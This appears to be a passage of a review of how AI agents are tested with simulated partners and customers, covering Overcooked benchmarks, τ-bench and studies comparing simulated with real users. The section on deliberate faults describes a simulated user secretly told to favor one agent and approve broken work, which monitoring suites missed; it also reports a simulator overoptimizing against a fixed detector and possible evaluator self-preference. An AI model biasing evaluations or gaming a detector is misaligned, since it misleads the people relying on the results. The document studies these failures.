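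Cloning also loses the rarer conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) examined the habits that most distinguish human Hanabi players from machines. One of these, an indirect way of referring to a card by color, had a measured effect of 61 percentage points in people and an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero in clones. A clone can therefore match people on common moves, and so on average, while missing the habits that make a human partner different. The study didn't measure the improved partners from the 2025 challenge, which may do better.

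Finally, a clone has no goals of its own. It reproduces the moves of people who were trying to score points, so it can't avoid onions out of dislike or block the door out of curiosity. Researchers can add goals through hidden rewards, as Yu and colleagues did, but they have to guess which preferences people will have.

### How much of the difficulty lies in the benchmark

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that Overcooked hardly tests coordination. In their view, agents mostly fail with new partners because they end up in situations they have never seen, not because their conventions conflict. In the ring example, the clockwise agent could turn around when it meets someone, but it hasn't learned to because it has never met anyone coming the other way.

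To test this, the researchers let ten self-trained agents play with each other and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, but started its games from the saved situations. No agent trained with a different one, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen | With own copy | With other agents | With own copy, after varied starts | With other agents, after varied starts |
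|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap to begin with, and varied starts removed nearly all of it in Forced Coordination. About 60% of the gap remained in Coordination Ring and 42% in Counter Circuit, the two kitchens with a loop, where conventions about direction matter most. Gessler and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say their method nearly closes the gap everywhere. Still, scores with other agents more than doubled in both of these kitchens. The benefit of varied starts also helps to explain why Fictitious Co-Play works without human data, since unskilled partners lead an agent into many unusual situations.

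However, good cross-play doesn't guarantee good play with people. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' self-trained agents played well with each other, but Carroll and colleagues' self-trained agents had done worse with human partners than the clone-trained agent. Gessler and colleagues tried the 2019 agents themselves and found that leaving plates on several counters in that kitchen made the agents stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. Independently trained agents can all be competent in the same narrow range of situations, which doesn't include the clutter a person leaves.

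OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where varied starts aren't enough. Each player sees only the nearby squares, and often only one can see which recipe to cook, so that player has to tell the other. Self-trained agents invent a code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen they scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with other agents, because wrong deliveries lose points. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which had done best with people in 2021, scored only 35 and 6, though Gessler and colleagues note that they used a small set of training partners. They tested only AI pairs, so it isn't known whether the methods that do best in the new kitchens also do best with people.

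### The tests in use in November 2026

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on playing Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, nearly all of which use the same kitchen for training and testing. Their method, CECP, varies both partners and kitchens. It trains partners by self-play across many randomly generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with those partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

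The team evaluated CECP in cross-play, with cloned partners and with 73 people. Each person played one short game with each of six agents, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. CECP came first in all three tests, although it had never trained in those kitchens and most of its rivals had trained only there. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. The team tested the benefit of predicting the next step only in cross-play, so it is unknown whether people would notice its absence.

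The cloned partners were still based on the recordings from 2019. The test clone for each kitchen was trained on five recorded games, or three for Forced Coordination. That is a very small sample of human behavior to base a benchmark score on.

| Study | People | Result of the new method with clones | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Far ahead | Ahead in three kitchens, level in two |
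| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | First | First |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | Ahead in one kitchen of three | Ahead in a different one of the three |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Ahead in both kitchens | Ahead in one, level with two rivals in the other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | First | First |

Every method that won with clones also won with human players, but the size of its lead and the kitchens where it led changed. These results probably overstate how well clones predict human results, because every winner was the paper's own method and a team is unlikely to pay for a human study of a new agent that fails with a clone. Strouse and colleagues say they used simulated partners to choose which agents to test with people, so an agent that did badly with clones but well with humans would never have reached the human study.

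*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a study, not yet run, to test directly whether rankings from cross-play hold with human partners. The paper's simulated partners have limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. They behave roughly like real players, but with less variety.

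## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

An agent that handles returns for a shop has to find out what the customer wants, so a simulated customer used to test it has to hold a conversation. Older tests of such agents used recorded conversations or simulated customers that followed hand-written rules. Recordings contain no reply to an agent that does something new, and the rules cover only situations their author thought of.

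*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to play the customer in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has an instruction that only the simulated customer sees, a database that the agent can read and change through software tools, and a written policy that the agent must follow. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools. When the customer ends the conversation, a program scores it, rather than a person or an LLM judge. The program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had asked for.

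### One retail task

1. The instruction tells GPT-4 that it is Mei Davis, in zip code 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".
2. The agent identifies her from her name and zip code, finds the order and looks up the cheaper versions.
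3. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to explain that she must choose. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. She picks the return. The agent lists the details, asks her to confirm, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
5. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

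The conversation can go many ways, but the outcome should always be the same. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran each task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote any instruction that allowed more than one result. The final check still misses some faults. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the policy but pass the check.

A simulated customer can present the same problem any number of times, so researchers can measure how consistently an agent solves it. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing a task on all eight of eight tries was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been only 2% (0.61⁸), so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. The simulated customer cost $0.23 per conversation.

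The simulated customer also made mistakes. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat together. The agent failed to apply the limit of one exchange per order and offered to start with one item. The simulated customer agreed, which made the second exchange impossible. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers don't know a shop's policies either, so a good agent should be able to handle this. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether a real customer would have agreed as readily.

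The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, gives the customer tools as well. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it adds 114 telecom tasks modeled on technical support, where the agent and the customer both have to act to fix the problem.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o. The team first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks. The team recruited about 40 people for each group it compared, and removed names and personality cues from the instructions.

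Before studying people, the team varied the model that played the customer across all 115 tasks. The agent completed 67.0% of them with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have given clearer explanations, or it may have seen the published tasks in training. In either case, two laboratories using different customer models could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

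With American participants, the agent completed 45.2% of the 18 tasks, against 50% in simulation. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. To measure the errors themselves, Seshadri and colleagues used

average gap = sum over levels of (share of human conversations) × |human success − simulated success|

which came to 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks that had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

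Part of the first difference is probably an artifact, because the team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to estimate simulated success. An agent with a 20% chance on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen for five failures should look easier on a retest with any customer. This can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because a retest should have moved those tasks slightly up, if at all, toward the 68% average across all retail tasks. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could shift the average a lot.

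The simulation also suited some people better than others:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Tasks completed | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups was clearer. Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between real and simulated users was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55 it was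 19 points, though only 22 speakers of the vernacular were in that age group. Because all the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of the vernacular were Black, the study can't show how much of these differences came from the wording of their messages.

Real and simulated customers wrote messages of similar length and took a similar number of turns, but simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real ones. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only about a quarter of those with real customers. In 62% of the failures with real customers, the participant was at fault for misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn little about helping confused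 customers.

Changing the instructions given to the simulated customer had mixed effects. Asking GPT-4o to be less polite narrowed the gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but widened it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai narrowed the gap for India by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi widened the gap for Kenya by 8.6. These shifts may be partly noise, because the team used five new runs to re-sort the tasks after each change.

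### Thirty-one models and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison that used all 165 tasks. In it, 451 people in the United States played the customer, with three people on each task, and 31 models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2. "Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates.

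| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also disclosed more at the start than people did. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed a name and zip code, ran into an authentication error, wasn't sure which order the purifier was in, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the agent what it needed in full sentences and finished in three turns.

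When a conversation went badly, people were blunter than simulated users. One participant answered the agent with "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, playing the user in the same task, apologized and moved on to another request. The evidence on pushback is weaker than the rest, because the team counted words and phrases across all messages without checking whether the agent had just made an error.

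An agent has an easier time with a customer who volunteers information and forgives mistakes. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than it did with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

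The team combined its measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behavior, it compared the model's rate M with the human rate H using

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite phrases, GPT-4o's rate of 49.0% and the human rate of 15.3% give a similarity score of 48. The index averages the similarity scores for four groups of such behaviors with two other scores, one for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users matched its success rates with people, and one for how closely the model's ratings of the agent matched human ratings. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

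A model can do well on one part of the index and poorly on another. GPT-4o had one of the least human styles among the leading models, yet its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of only 9.6 points across difficulty levels, slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people on average, but its success rates were 17.2 points off. A researcher who cares only about success rates would therefore do better with GPT-4o. The 8.1-point difference between groups of people also suggests that some of the gap in the four-country study is ordinary variation between people.

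### The simulated customer as evaluator

After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey. GPT-5.1 rated the experience more highly than people did. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. Self-preference may have contributed to the higher ratings, since both the agent and the evaluator were OpenAI models.

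The participants also disagreed with the benchmark's program. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the program, which can't recognize an acceptable alternative or a partial success. Later audits did find errors in some tasks. But the participants had no correct final database to check the result against, so some may have accepted a wrong booking, much as the hurried programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong code.

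The human data may understate how difficult real customers are, because the team used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants hadn't followed their instructions with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher would have kept. Removing careless participants makes the comparison fairer, but some real customers are careless too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 kinds of application and found the same lack of friction in the simulated users.

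Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini's faults as a simulated user by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Ten deliberate faults

A high score on an index like this is useful only if a bad simulator would get a low one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. They started with real sessions where people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. A model summarized each person's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping, and a simulated user with that profile repeated the session with a new agent. The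 team then ran the session again with one of ten faults added, such as a changed goal, a switch of language or an instruction to approve broken work.

Four existing evaluation suites were tested on ten faults in simulated users. SimulatorArena checks whether a simulated user writes and behaves like the real one and whether its ratings of agents are sound. VISTA checks whether the simulated user is consistent with its profile. SWE-Together checks whether it makes the original requests and keeps to them. The suite from the Sim2Real study compares message statistics across many conversations. A suite counted as catching a fault if any of its scores reliably fell. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five, and the Sim2Real suite caught none.

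All four missed a simulated user that was biased towards one agent. The team had told this user to play down that agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, while keeping the original goal, requirements and style. Every other agent still faced the normal simulated user. The bias changed the favoured agent's scores and its place in the ranking.

The suites missed the bias mainly because they check for faults within individual conversations. The biased user still wrote naturally, pursued the right goal and matched its profile. Its feedback was unfair only compared with what other agents got for similar work, and most of the scores don't account for which agent took part. Some combined scores even rose. SWE-Together, for example, counts signs of frustration against a simulator, and a user that overlooks errors shows fewer of them. An instruction to approve broken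 work raised the combined scores of three suites.

SimulatorArena does compare agents, and it came close to catching the bias. The agreement between its ranking and a reference ranking fell by 0.03, but the uncertainty interval reached zero. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own suite, which ranks agents by how often users accept their work or end the session, minus how often they correct or reject it, and compares the result with a ranking from real users' reactions. Agreement between those two rankings fell by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. This suite caught all ten faults, but the team had designed it in response to what the others had missed. When the biased user appeared in only a tenth of the chosen agent's sessions, the suite's ranking measure was barely better than chance at telling the biased set from a clean one.

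Human raters also had trouble spotting the damage by reading the conversations. When they saw a normal and a damaged version side by side, they picked out the damaged one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the fault was favoritism, they picked it out 53% of the time.

The team also applied its suite to six undamaged simulators, using 351 real sessions. Four of them show how the strengths differ:

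| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Behavior as a group | Faithfulness to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's, with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| The team's own, with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| τ²-bench's, with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

As in the Sim2Real study, the most lifelike simulator wasn't the most useful. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.67. That means it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs correctly, while the simulator with Claude Sonnet 5 got about 26 right. One replay suggests how such errors arise. A user had asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the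 simulated user called both results "perfect".

### A simulator trained on real conversations

Earlier simulators trained on real users' messages sounded natural but wandered off the task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained first on the users' side of real chatbot conversations and then with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on whether the simulated user conveys everything in its instructions, stops at the right time and is classified as real by a small detector of simulated users.

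The simulator overoptimized against a fixed detector within 75 steps. It learned to write much longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled the detector without making the conversation more natural. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, much like retraining a proxy reward model on a policy's new answers.

UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to convey at least 80% of the instructions, end properly, avoid basic faults such as copying the instructions, and fool at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, but more than half of its conversations still failed this fairly lenient test. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, stayed on task but fooled a detector only 10.2% of the time. These scores describe only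 the conversations. Because style and success rates were only loosely related in the Sim2Real study, an agent's results with UserLM-2.0 would still need to be compared with its results with people.

### The case for simulated customers

People can't replace simulated customers in every test. A participant who has done a task once knows the answer, so the same person can't play that customer in eight fresh trials or for 20 different agents. Tests with people also take a lot of time. For a 10-point difference between two agents' success rates to equal two standard errors, each agent needs about 180 conversations. At the nine or ten minutes per task that Seshadri and colleagues planned for, that is nearly 30 hours of participants' time per agent.

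An inflated success rate affects the choice between agents only if an easygoing simulated customer helps some agents more than others, for instance those that never learned to ask for missing information. Neither of the two large human studies can show whether this happens, because people worked with only one agent in each. The Kendall correlations are more direct evidence, and they suggest that a simulator ranks most pairs of agents correctly but can misorder agents of similar quality.

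Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers compare many agents using simulated customers, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people as the customers and report whether the agents still rank in the same order. The smaller set would cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks.
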